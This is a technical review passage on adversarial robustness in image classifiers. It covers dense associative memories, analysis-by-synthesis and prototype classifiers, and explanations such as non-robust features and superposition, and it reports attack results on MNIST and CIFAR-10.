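Y_α = tanh( β Σ_μ [ F(m_μ + u_μα − r_μα) − F(m_μ − u_μα − r_μα) ] )

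F(s) = sⁿ if s is positive, and 0 otherwise

Here m_μ is the match between memory μ and the image, calculated as the sum of each pixel times the memory's weight for that pixel. u_μα is the memory's weight for label α, and r_μα is the sum of its weights for the other nine labels. The two terms compare switching label α on with leaving it off, and β sets how sharply the output responds.

The power n controls how many memories affect the label. If the label weights are small compared with the match, each memory contributes roughly 2n · u · mⁿ⁻¹. At n = 2, a memory with a match of 10 counts 1.25 times as much as one with a match of 8, much as in a layer of ReLU units. At n = 30, it counts about 650 times as much, so the best-matching memory nearly determines the label alone, as in a nearest-prototype classifier.

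At n = 2, images of the weights show that the learned memories are patterns useful for several digits. By n = 30, most memories look like one whole digit, though not a copy of any training image. Test error stays between 1.4% and 1.8% across the range of n. Krotov and Hopfield trained every version with backpropagation, not the later Hebbian rule named after them, so the change from features to prototypes came from the power n rather than the learning rule.

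Each attack started from a clean digit and followed the gradient towards the network's second-choice label until the network scored the two labels equally. For n = 2 and n = 3, the result looked like the original digit with some speckle. For n = 30, it looked like two digits morphed together, or like the first digit with a faint trace of the second, as expected from the geometry of prototypes.

They then moved each of the 10,000 test images one step past this boundary and tested the other networks on the resulting images. The n = 30 network correctly classified 97% of the images made on the networks with n = 2 and n = 3, but images made on the n = 30 network fooled the low-power ones. Krotov and Hopfield do not count this as a failure, since those images contain part of another digit.

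This result covers only attacks transferred from other networks, so the paper's title overstates it. Attacks made on the n = 30 network itself cause about 99% errors because the procedure continues until the label changes. The useful measurement would be how far each image had to move, but the paper reports no distances or budgets. Its assessment of the images relies on their appearance, without labels from human testers. The transferred images were also only just past the decision boundary of the network they were made on. They still fooled the other low-power network, but a slightly larger change in the same direction might have fooled the n = 30 network too.

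A second experiment started from random noise and followed the gradient towards each label. The low-power networks produced meaningless speckle that they labelled with confidence, while the n = 30 network produced plausible digits. The n = 30 network gave its top label for the speckle a probability of only about 10%, the same as chance. Low confidence is appropriate for meaningless images, but an attacker who starts from a real 4 can stay close to real digits.

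Later work has mostly developed the theory. *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting* (Thériault and Tantari, 2024) derives a formula for the robustness of a simplified memory that must recover a hidden pattern of +1s and −1s from noisy examples. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives the intuition for the prototype case. When the stored examples are close to the true pattern, an attack that drives the network towards one of them retrieves something meaningful. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) measures how many units an adversary can flip while a memory is being recalled, which is a different task from classifying digits. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) still lists the link between the power n and resistance to attack as something to investigate.

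None of these results shows how large a change is needed to fool the n = 30 digit network. If its boundaries behave like those between GLVQ prototypes, I would be surprised if the change had to be much larger than 2 in L2 or 0.2 in L∞.

A minimum-distance attack on the n = 2 and n = 30 networks would settle whether they resist attack. It would need to use the outputs before the tanh, so that saturation could not shrink the gradient.

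### Analysis by synthesis

A single prototype cannot cover every way of writing a 4. Schott and colleagues were critical of adversarial training and looked for an alternative. They replaced the prototypes with ten generators, one for each digit. Their classifier, called analysis by synthesis, picks the digit whose generator can best reproduce the image.

Each generator is the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn a short list of numbers, the code z, into an image. The one for 4s learns only from 4s. To classify an image x, the program searches for the code that gives each digit c its best score:

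score_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

Here G_c(z) is the generated image, σ sets how much a mismatch counts, and the penalty discourages codes that are unusual for that digit. The search tries 8,000 random codes per digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. A variational autoencoder also has an encoder that estimates the code in one pass, but Schott and colleagues use it only in training, because an attacker could fool it as they could any other network.

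The squared distance in the score makes it possible to estimate how much change the classifier must tolerate. Let r be the distance from x to the best generated image of the right digit, and d the distance to the nearest image that any other generator can produce. A change of length ε can raise the first distance to at most r + ε and lower the second to no less than d − ε. Leaving out the penalties, the label is safe as long as

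ε < (d − r) / 2

This is the quick bound for prototypes, with every image a generator can make treated as a prototype. For MNIST, the full bound averages 0.69 in L2. It assumes that the search has found the closest image each generator can make, so it is not quite a proof.

The search also hinders ordinary gradient attacks, so Schott and colleagues estimated gradients by changing pixels and rerunning the classifier. They also used transferred images, the Boundary Attack and an attack built for this design, which finds the rival digit's best reconstruction and blends it into the image 1% at a time. The classifier's binary version rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 first. Each table cell again gives the median change and the accuracy at the budget. L0 counts changed pixels.

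| Classifier | Clean | L2, ε = 1.5 | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L0, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training image | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

Analysis by synthesis had the best L2 result in the study, but its accuracy was only 8% at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Rounding fixed this weakness but halved its accuracy under L2 attacks. Rounding causes the same tradeoff in an ordinary network. No version is robust under all three norms.

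Voráček and Hein's exact calculation shows that Schott and colleagues' attacks were close to the strongest possible against the classifier that stores the training images. The attacks left 53% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5, and the exact figure is 52.1%. Analysis by synthesis is harder to attack because of its search, so a better attack could still lower its accuracy from 80%. The large gap between its bound of 0.69 and the median attack of 2.3 is less worrying than it looks, because the equivalent bound for prototypes was too low by a factor of five.

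Analysis by synthesis has a robust accuracy of at most 80%, so it is at best slightly more robust than Voráček and Hein's prototypes, whose exact robust accuracy is 75.5%. Its clearest advantage is on clean digits, where its error rate is 1.0%, compared with 2.7% for the prototypes.

The smallest changes that fool analysis by synthesis often make a digit look halfway between two classes. Schott and colleagues think this is how a classifier should fail. But a classifier can also keep its original label after people would read the image as a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and their L0 changes altered the label that people gave to 55% of the digits. Fooling the binary version of analysis by synthesis takes 36 changed pixels on a typical digit, so some of its apparent L0 robustness may come from keeping labels that are no longer correct. The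 same doubt applies to the median L∞ change of 0.44 needed to fool it. A network with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4 agreed with people on only 12% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand within that limit.

Other classifiers built on generative models have not done better at large L∞ budgets. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) compares seven MNIST networks under a white-box momentum attack. The best kept 84% accuracy at ε = 0.1, but none kept more than 21% at ε = 0.3.

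### Building the strokes in

Satkiewicz (2024), in *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, designed a small network so that people could read every layer. It has about 5,000 parameters and tells 3s from 5s, a pair that attacks often confuse. Its four layers work as follows:

1. A smooth double step turns each pixel into roughly "off", "undecided" or "on".
2. A 5-by-5 filter, tried in 32 rotations, checks whether the pixel lies on a bright line.
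3. Eight learned shapes, each in 32 slightly shifted, turned or stretched poses, look for parts of a 3 or a 5. Only the best-matching pose counts.
4. A final layer calls the image a 3 if it finds one of the four shapes for 3 and none of the four for 5, and the reverse for a 5.

Satkiewicz calls a pattern and its permitted variations a semantic feature. Training used ordinary gradient descent on images with random noise added, but no attacked digits. The network reached 99.5% clean accuracy and about 92% under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Guessing between two labels gives about 50%, so this result can't be compared with results on all ten digits. A version for the full MNIST set, with 50 shapes and about 20,000 parameters, had 98% clean accuracy and about 80% under AutoAttack. The latter score is below those of the best certified networks, but impressive for a network of this size trained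 without attacked images.

The shapes in the third layer are easy to recognise, but they are not the source of the robustness. Satkiewicz removed parts of the network and found that the double step raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 86%. Noise in training added about 62 points and the line filter about 6, while cutting the number of shapes from eight to two lowered accuracy by only 2 points. A classifier that applies the shapes directly to the pixels is easily fooled.

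The learned steps lie at 0.365 and 0.556, so an L∞ change of 0.3 pushes neither a blank pixel nor a fully inked one across a step. The first layer is a softer form of rounding that suits changes of this size almost perfectly. With a change above 0.365, an attacker can push blank pixels over the first step, and accuracy presumably falls quickly.

The network also kept about 89% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5, but this result is more doubtful. The attack was a version of PGD, and thresholds can hide L2 weaknesses from gradient attacks, as they probably did in Mądry and colleagues' network. Satkiewicz also ran the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, but shows only example images from it. The changes in those images often make a 3 look partly like a 5. The 89% could be nearly right if the line filter blocks isolated dots, as it may, but checking it requires measuring accuracy under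 a gradient-free attack.

### Why photographs are harder

These designs work on digits because two images of the same digit often have ink in the same places. In photographs, moving the camera or changing the light alters most of the pixels but not the object. On CIFAR-10, a GLVQ classifier that Voráček and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 48.6%, and a first attempt at analysis by synthesis reached 54%. Analysis by synthesis also needs a separate generator and a separate search for every class. Satkiewicz's method requires someone to specify which variations leave a feature unchanged, which is easy for a pen stroke but much harder for a dog.

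A better distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the original task. A nearest-neighbour classifier would make no mistakes if images of the same thing were always closer under its distance than images of different things.

The usual compromise is to let a deep network transform the image and then compare the result with prototypes. Voráček and Hein did this with a distance based on the layers of AlexNet, an older photograph classifier. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 80.3%, and they could certify 40.5% at the radius they tested, measured with the same distance. But ordinary L∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel, reduced accuracy to 23% at 2/255 and to zero at 8/255.

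*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) explains why deep prototype classifiers can lose their robustness guarantee and tries to fix the problem. If the network never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, a safe radius of ε around the transformed image guarantees a safe radius of ε/L around the original. For example, if ε = 1 and L = 10, the guaranteed radius is 0.1. An ordinary network has no useful limit on L, so the guarantee is lost. Matrix GLVQ has the same weakness, but with a matrix in place of the deep network.

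Khan and colleagues' remedy adds a little noise to each training image and penalises the network if the transformed image moves too far. On MNIST, with one prototype per digit, clean accuracy was about 98% with or without the penalty. Under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.2, accuracy was about 53% with it and close to zero without it. The median L∞ change needed to fool GLVQ on raw pixels was 0.19, so the penalty roughly restores the robustness lost by adding the deep network. They used only gradient attacks, with a single PGD start, so the 53% may be somewhat high.

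An older defence, from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also learns prototypes in a network's hidden layers. Its accuracy on MNIST under white-box PGD at ε = 0.3 was 19.9%, compared with zero for the ordinary network.

The penalty was much less successful on CIFAR-10. The trained network exceeded the intended stretch on 95% of the sampled pairs, compared with 25% on MNIST. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average L2 change of 0.194 to fool the prototype classifier, with or without the penalty.

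## Why might interpretable features and robustness go together?

Attacks on adversarially trained networks and on prototype classifiers often change a digit in ways that people recognise, while attacks on ordinary networks usually look like noise. Researchers have offered at least five explanations. Several can be true at once, but they give different causes for the weakness of ordinary networks and so lead to different predictions.

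| Explanation | Why ordinary networks are easy to fool | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry of the weights | They rely on directions in which the images barely vary | Weights that resemble the difference between average digits resist L2 attacks best |
| Non-robust features | The images contain faint patterns that really do predict the label | A network that learns only these patterns can still classify clean images |
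| Entangled features | The faint patterns are fragments of recognisable shapes | Such a network also beats chance on images that contain only recognisable patterns |
| Smoothness | The loss changes steeply around each image | Any training that flattens the loss makes perturbations recognisable |
| Superposition | Layers store more features than they have dimensions | Networks with less overlap between features are harder to fool |

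### Templates and accuracy in a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier separates 3s from 7s, and the images are shifted so that the average 3 is μ and the average 7 is −μ. As an image, μ looks like a 3 with a 7 subtracted from it. The classifier labels an image x as a 3 if w·x is positive, where w is its weight vector.

Averaged over the 3s, the L2 distance to the boundary, or margin, is

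w·μ / ‖w‖₂ = ‖μ‖₂ cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and μ. The margin is largest when θ is zero, so the weights that keep the digits furthest from the boundary, on average, are a recognisable template. This is also the nearest-prototype classifier with one average image per digit.

The most accurate weights usually differ from the template. If the images of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, these weights are Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the component of μ along each independent direction by the variance in that direction. A direction in which the classes differ only slightly can therefore get a very large weight if the images within each class hardly vary along it. In digit images, such directions tend to look like noise.

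If two pixels have μ = (1, 0.1) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.05, the most accurate weights are (1, 40), so the pixel with the tiny difference dominates.

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Average L2 margin | Average L∞ margin | Accuracy at L2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, (1, 40) | 98.7% | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0% |
| Template, (1, 0.1) | 84.4% | 1.005 | 0.92 | 69.4% |
| First pixel only, (1, 0) | 84.1% | 1.000 | 1.00 | 69.1% |

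The argument that robust weights should look like a digit holds only for L2. Under L∞, the average margin is w·μ / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This is largest when all the weight is on the single pixel where the classes differ most. Plotted as an image, those weights are a single dot, which doesn't look like a digit. One pixel is not enough to classify digits well, so in practice training keeps several strong pixels, as in Tsipras and colleagues' experiment with 5s and 7s.

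In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) tested the L2 case on 3s and 7s. They trained linear classifiers with seven strengths of regularisation, which penalises large weights. With the strongest penalty, the weights were about 4° from the template. With the weakest, they were about 83° away and looked like random noise. By the cosine formula, that angle cuts the average margin to about an eighth of its maximum.

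However, test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty, not where the weights were noisy. The noise appeared when the classifier began to overfit its training images. Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting also makes deep networks easy to fool.

Another of their experiments fits the formula for accurate weights better. Rescaling each pixel by how much it varies lowered the test error slightly, to 1.2%. The resulting weights were more than 85° from the template and concentrated on a few pixels near the edge of the image, so an attacker could change the label without touching the digit. A digit classifier can therefore be fragile even when it is accurate, not only when it overfits.

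A classifier can be fragile along a direction that doesn't help it classify digits. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) took a classifier for 3s and 7s and added weight along a direction in which real digits never vary, such as the brightness of border pixels that are always blank. Its performance on real digits stayed the same, but as the added weight grew, smaller changes along that direction were enough to fool it.

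### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks are easy to fool mainly because they learn patterns that are truly predictive. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

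average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst change to each image:

average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The second pixel in the example above is such a feature at a budget of 0.5. It almost always indicates the right class, but its average value is only 0.1 from zero, so an attacker can easily reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so it does not penalize a classifier for relying on such a pixel.

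Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. They gave each training image a new target label and attacked the image until an ordinary network predicted that label. For example, a picture of a cat might still look like a cat after the attack, but the network would call it a dog. They then trained a new network on these images using the target labels, which looked wrong to a person.

The new network nevertheless reached 63.3% accuracy on clean, correctly labelled test images when the target labels were chosen at random. Guessing would have given 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real dogs.

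In a stricter version, every class had a fixed target, so all cats were labelled "dog", for example. A network that learned the visible shapes would call real cats dogs and get nearly everything wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training images. For each image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these rebuilt images produced a network with good accuracy on clean images and under attack. When they rebuilt the images with an ordinary network, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. So changing only the training images can make a large difference to robustness.

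Their theory connects this to recognisable gradients. For two Gaussian classes, they show that L2 adversarial training learns the true mean but replaces the covariance Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ generally falls as the budget grows. The added terms make low-variance directions look more variable than they are, so the classifier trusts them less. With λ = 10 in the two-pixel example, the second pixel's weight falls from 40 times the first pixel's to about the same size. The average L2 margin rises from 0.125 to 0.77, and clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to 86%. The weights, and so the input gradient, move towards the template.

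If this account is right, an accurate picture of an ordinary network's features should look partly meaningless to people. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce cleaner pictures may hide patterns that the network uses.

### Objections to non-robust features

Gabriel Goh objected that the perturbations in the random-label experiment might also contain traces of robust features, and found that these traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. These traces cannot explain the result with fixed targets, because robust features there point to the wrong label.

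Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious problem. He constructed adversarial images that could not teach a new network to classify clean images, and whose perturbations did not transfer between networks. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of one network rather than useful patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful, non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

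Nakkiran's result also fits the account of transfer in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features". That paper reports an experiment in which five network designs were trained on the mislabelled images with fixed targets. Attacks made on the original network more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images, which suggests that perturbations transfer when two networks pick up the same fragile patterns.

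*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether a pattern is a real feature just because it is useful in one kind of training. It extends the comparison to self-supervised learning, where networks learn from images without labels. A pattern that helps only a network trained to predict labels may be closer to a shortcut than to a general property of the images.

The experiments also used colour photographs, whereas the nearly binary pixels of MNIST leave less room for faint textures. The rescaled classifier for 3s and 7s suggests that digits also contain some useful, fragile patterns, but it doesn't show that they matter as much as in photographs.

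### Fragments of recognisable shapes

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, recognisable patterns, such as the nose of a dog. On a digit, the equivalent might be the few pixels that close the top of a 9. An attacker can alter such a fragment with a small change, which looks like noise because the rest of the shape is missing. Alternatively, these features may respond to accidental regularities in the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible object.

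To compare the two possibilities, they trained networks on mislabelled attacked images, as Ilyas and colleagues had, so that only fragile patterns were useful in training. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from the features of adversarially trained networks, in which only robust patterns should be useful. If the fragile patterns were unrelated to the recognisable ones, the networks should do no better than chance.

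On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the networks trained with random labels scored 21% to 23%. The networks trained with fixed wrong labels scored only 11% to 14%, but they should have scored below chance if they had learned only accidental patterns and misleading shapes. On nine classes of small ImageNet photographs, where chance is about 11%, the networks trained with random labels scored 24% to 31%, and those trained with fixed wrong labels scored 22% to 24%.

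These results support some entanglement, but the effect is small. An ordinary network scored between 56% and 80% on the same rebuilt CIFAR-10 images. The rebuilding is also approximate, so a few fragile patterns may have survived in the test images and raised the scores.

The explanation also predicts that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks will transfer to other networks better than those made on ordinary ones. If fragments belong to larger shapes, an attack on an adversarially trained network has to change the larger shape, which should also disturb the fragments that other networks rely on. Springer and colleagues found that these perturbations did transfer better.

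### Smoothness and the direction of the boundary

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, start from the training objective rather than the images. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL(x)

An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can raise the second term by at most ε‖∇ₓL‖₂, and one with an L∞ budget by at most ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. Adversarial training with small budgets therefore comes close to minimising

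L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖

with the norm that matches the attack. The first term turns the boundary so that it separates the classes. The second flattens the loss around each training image. Helland and VanHoudnos propose that these two effects together are enough to make perturbations recognisable. A boundary that separates the classes points the gradient from one class towards another, and smoothness stops it from changing direction erratically between nearby images.

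In a linear classifier, the L2 penalty acts much like the regularisation that moved the weights of Tanay and Griffin's classifier towards the template. The L∞ penalty instead limits the sum of the absolute weights, which favours large weights on a few pixels.

The evidence for deep networks consists of example images. In one, Helland and VanHoudnos perturbed a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird towards the label "ship". As the allowed perturbation grew, the image made using an adversarially trained network came to resemble a ship, but the one made using an ordinary network still looked like a noisy bird. Other smoothness penalties also produced recognisable perturbations, and those that gave less robustness generally gave less recognisable images. These comparisons support the idea that adversarial images are not essential in training, but nobody measured how often people recognised the perturbed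 images.

The approximation is also inaccurate at the budgets common for digits, because robustness at a given budget requires smoothness across the whole budget, while a penalty on the gradient at the clean image controls only the immediate surroundings. To first order, the penalty is equivalent to training on FGSM images, and digit networks trained that way can fail almost completely under PGD. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, also smooths a network but does not stop strong attacks.

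Helland and VanHoudnos deliberately write "human-recognizability" instead of "interpretability". A gradient that looks like a ship does not show how the network reached its decision, and a smooth network can have recognisable gradients even when its individual hidden units are hard to interpret.

### How features interfere in superposition

Superposition is a possible cause inside the hidden layers. A layer with two units has two dimensions, so it can hold two features at right angles. It can hold three if their directions overlap. Place them 120° apart:

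v₁ = (1, 0),  v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's activity is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. To read the first feature, the next layer multiplies h by v₁ and gets

v₁ · h = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

The last two terms are interference. They cause little trouble if the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one image. When only the first feature is present, with strength 0.8, the three readings are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which gives the right answer.

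An attacker can create combinations of features that real images rarely contain. Suppose a later unit treats the first feature as present when that feature's reading exceeds 0.5. Raising each of the other two features from 0 to 0.35 lowers the reading from 0.8 to 0.45, so the unit treats the first feature as absent even though its strength has not changed. If the attacker can also weaken the first feature, an L∞ change of just over 0.15 is enough. If the three features were at right angles, the attacker would need a change of 0.3.

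The effect grows with the number of features. If n features of equal length are spread evenly through m dimensions, a change of a given L2 size can move each feature's reading √(n/m) times as far as it could without overlap. That factor is 1.2 for three features in two dimensions and 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

Superposition could also explain why ordinary networks are hard to interpret. If many features share a few units, each unit responds to several unrelated things, and a picture of its weights mixes them together. A perturbation would look like noise because it slightly changes many features that are unrelated except that their directions overlap with the attacker's target.

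### Superposition in toy models

Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed the link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it in a network that compresses 100 artificial features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. The network stores more features when they are sparser, so they controlled superposition by varying sparsity. They limited each attack to an L2 change of 10% of the average input's length and measured its success by the increase in reconstruction error.

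Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse by training the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinarily trained network had about twice as much interference on average.

Vulnerability seems to depend on which features overlap as well as how many. It dropped at the point where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. The main attack took only one gradient step, so a stronger attack might change the size of these effects.

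*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied classification instead. Each artificial input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. An attack counts as successful only if the network's answer changes while the right answer stays the same.

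Overlap allows such an attack only in some arrangements. With three classes spaced at 120°, interference changes the scores but preserves their order. With four classes in two dimensions, class 3 might point opposite class 1, and class 4 opposite class 2. The scores for classes 1 and 2 are then a₁ − a₃ and a₂ − a₄. An input with evidence (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) belongs to class 1. Raising the evidence for class 3 to 0.25 lowers the class 1 score to 0.35, below the class 2 score of 0.4. The network then outputs class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence.

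For an attack from class j to class k, Stevinson and colleagues derive the best L2 perturbation as

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Here Wₑ holds the weights into the narrow layer, and w_j and w_k are the weights that read out the two classes. PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 with this direction. The formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores in a linear network, so PGD should follow it whether or not features overlap. The match confirms that the attack works properly, but it is only weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability.

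Changing the amount of superposition is a better test. In an independent replication in 2026, robust accuracy rose to 97.3% when a five-dimensional layer held only five classes, so each class could have its own direction. The table shows robust accuracy (%) as the number of classes per dimension increased.

| Classes per dimension | Two-dimensional layer | Five-dimensional layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 97.3 |
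| 2 | 79.5 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 18.7 | 30.1 |

The original experiments showed the same downward trend, but some of their numbers were too high. With two classes per dimension in a five-dimensional layer, robust accuracy was 87.2% in the original and 70.5% in the replication. The replication used random starting points, larger steps and five restarts, which the original paper described but its released code left out. There is strong evidence, at least in this toy task, that more superposition makes a network easier to fool.

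When networks share similar overlaps between features, an attack on one can also work on another. The best perturbation depends only on the angles between the directions in the narrow layer, so rotating all the directions together doesn't change it. When Stevinson and colleagues made the input features correlated, separately trained networks learned similar arrangements of these directions, and the transfer rate rose from 5% to as much as 98%.

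Adversarial examples can also arise without superposition. Stevinson and colleagues also attacked a network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113 using features at right angles to one another. Small perturbations still caused errors by disturbing the wave-like patterns it used for the calculation. The linear classifiers for 3s and 7s are also easy to fool, even though they have no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

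### Superposition in trained image networks

The evidence from image networks is weaker because nobody knows the full list of features in a real network or can directly control how much they overlap. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only the directions for the classes. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small patches, on CIFAR-10. They then froze it and added a narrow layer before the ten class scores. The table shows the clean accuracy and the share of it that remained under L∞ PGD, both in per cent.

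| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Share kept at ε = 0.01 | Share kept at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 81.8 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 76 | 77.0 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 67 | 69.6 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 54 | 61.7 | 4.9 |

Crowding the classes into fewer dimensions made the network easier to fool. But even with ten dimensions, enough for each class to have its own direction, an attack at 0.05 removed almost 90% of its accuracy, so most of the weakness must come from something other than crowding, perhaps smaller features in earlier layers. The narrower layers also lowered clean accuracy, which probably left more images close to a boundary and made them easier to attack regardless of crowding.

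Gorton and Lewis studied features in earlier layers of ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet photographs with different amounts of L2 adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features in a large learned dictionary. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since features in superposition should be harder to separate.

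Adversarial training could lower the reconstruction error in another way. If it makes a network ignore faint patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues suggest, the layer has less detail to represent and is easier to reconstruct, even if its remaining features overlap as much as before. The experiment also changed only robustness, so it can't show that reducing superposition would make an image network harder to fool.

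*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the entropy of sparse-autoencoder activity to estimate how many units a layer would need to hold its features without interference. Adversarial training sometimes raised this number while making the network more robust, although it should always lower the number if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability. The number tended to fall when the task was demanding for the size of the network and to rise when the network had capacity to spare.

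Classifying digits is easy for most modern networks, and a hidden layer with hundreds of units has ample room for ten separate class directions. Adversarial training on MNIST may therefore increase the number of features a network stores. If so, reduced superposition is probably not what makes the network's gradients follow the strokes of a digit.

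## Does the interpretability of a network's features predict how easily it is fooled?

If any of these explanations is right, looking at a network's features should give some idea of how well it will resist attacks. The strong version of this claim is that more interpretable networks are harder to fool, and vice versa.

There is fairly good evidence that robust networks have more interpretable features. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* predicts this because a robust network has learned to ignore changes that people also ignore. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial training moves input gradients closer to the set of plausible images, which would make them easier to recognise. The effect isn't limited to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*,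 found it under randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

The first half would be more useful because, if it were true, people could judge a network's robustness by looking at its features, or make it robust by making its features readable.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers should choose their measure of interpretability before they run any attack. They can display many aspects of a network, and once they know the attack results, they can easily find one that looks more interpretable in the more robust network. The measure must also differ from robustness itself, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

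Testing whether interpretability predicts robustness requires several networks, because with only two, the more interpretable network would also be more robust half the time by chance. The networks should have similar clean accuracy, and the attacks should pass the usual checks for gradient masking.

Experiments that train a network to be interpretable can also be circular. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) point out in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that if a network gets its recognisable gradients from some form of robust training, its robustness may come from that training and not from the gradients. Each of the main studies meets only some of these conditions.

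### Training the input gradient to be readable

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained digit networks to have readable gradients and then attacked them. For each training digit, they took the gradient g of the right label's score and compared it with a target map m. The loss was

cross-entropy − λ₁ cos(g, m) + λ₂ ‖g‖₂

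The cosine is 1 when the gradient points the same way as the map, so the second term rewards that alignment. The third term keeps the gradient small. Training used only clean digits.

The best target maps came from a network adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 1.5. Noack and colleagues averaged its gradient over 50 noisy copies of each digit, a technique called SmoothGrad, and set the small values to zero. People can interpret the resulting maps. In the map for a 3, for example, the negative values mark places where extra ink would turn it into a 6 or an 8.

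Several controls help separate the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its size. One used the same maps with their pixels shuffled, another used maps from an ordinary network, and a third penalised the size of the gradients for all ten scores without using maps. The table shows MNIST accuracy (%) under 40-step PGD with L∞ budgets.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
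| Ordinary | 99.5 | 78.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 98.1 | 91.2 | 60.6 | 29.4 |
| Shuffled maps | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.4 | 26.3 |
| SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network | 98.0 | 90.4 | 56.0 | 28.7 |
| SmoothGrad maps from the adversarially trained network | 98.2 | 92.4 | 66.9 | 41.2 |
| Adversarial training, L2 1.5 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 73.0 | 32.1 |

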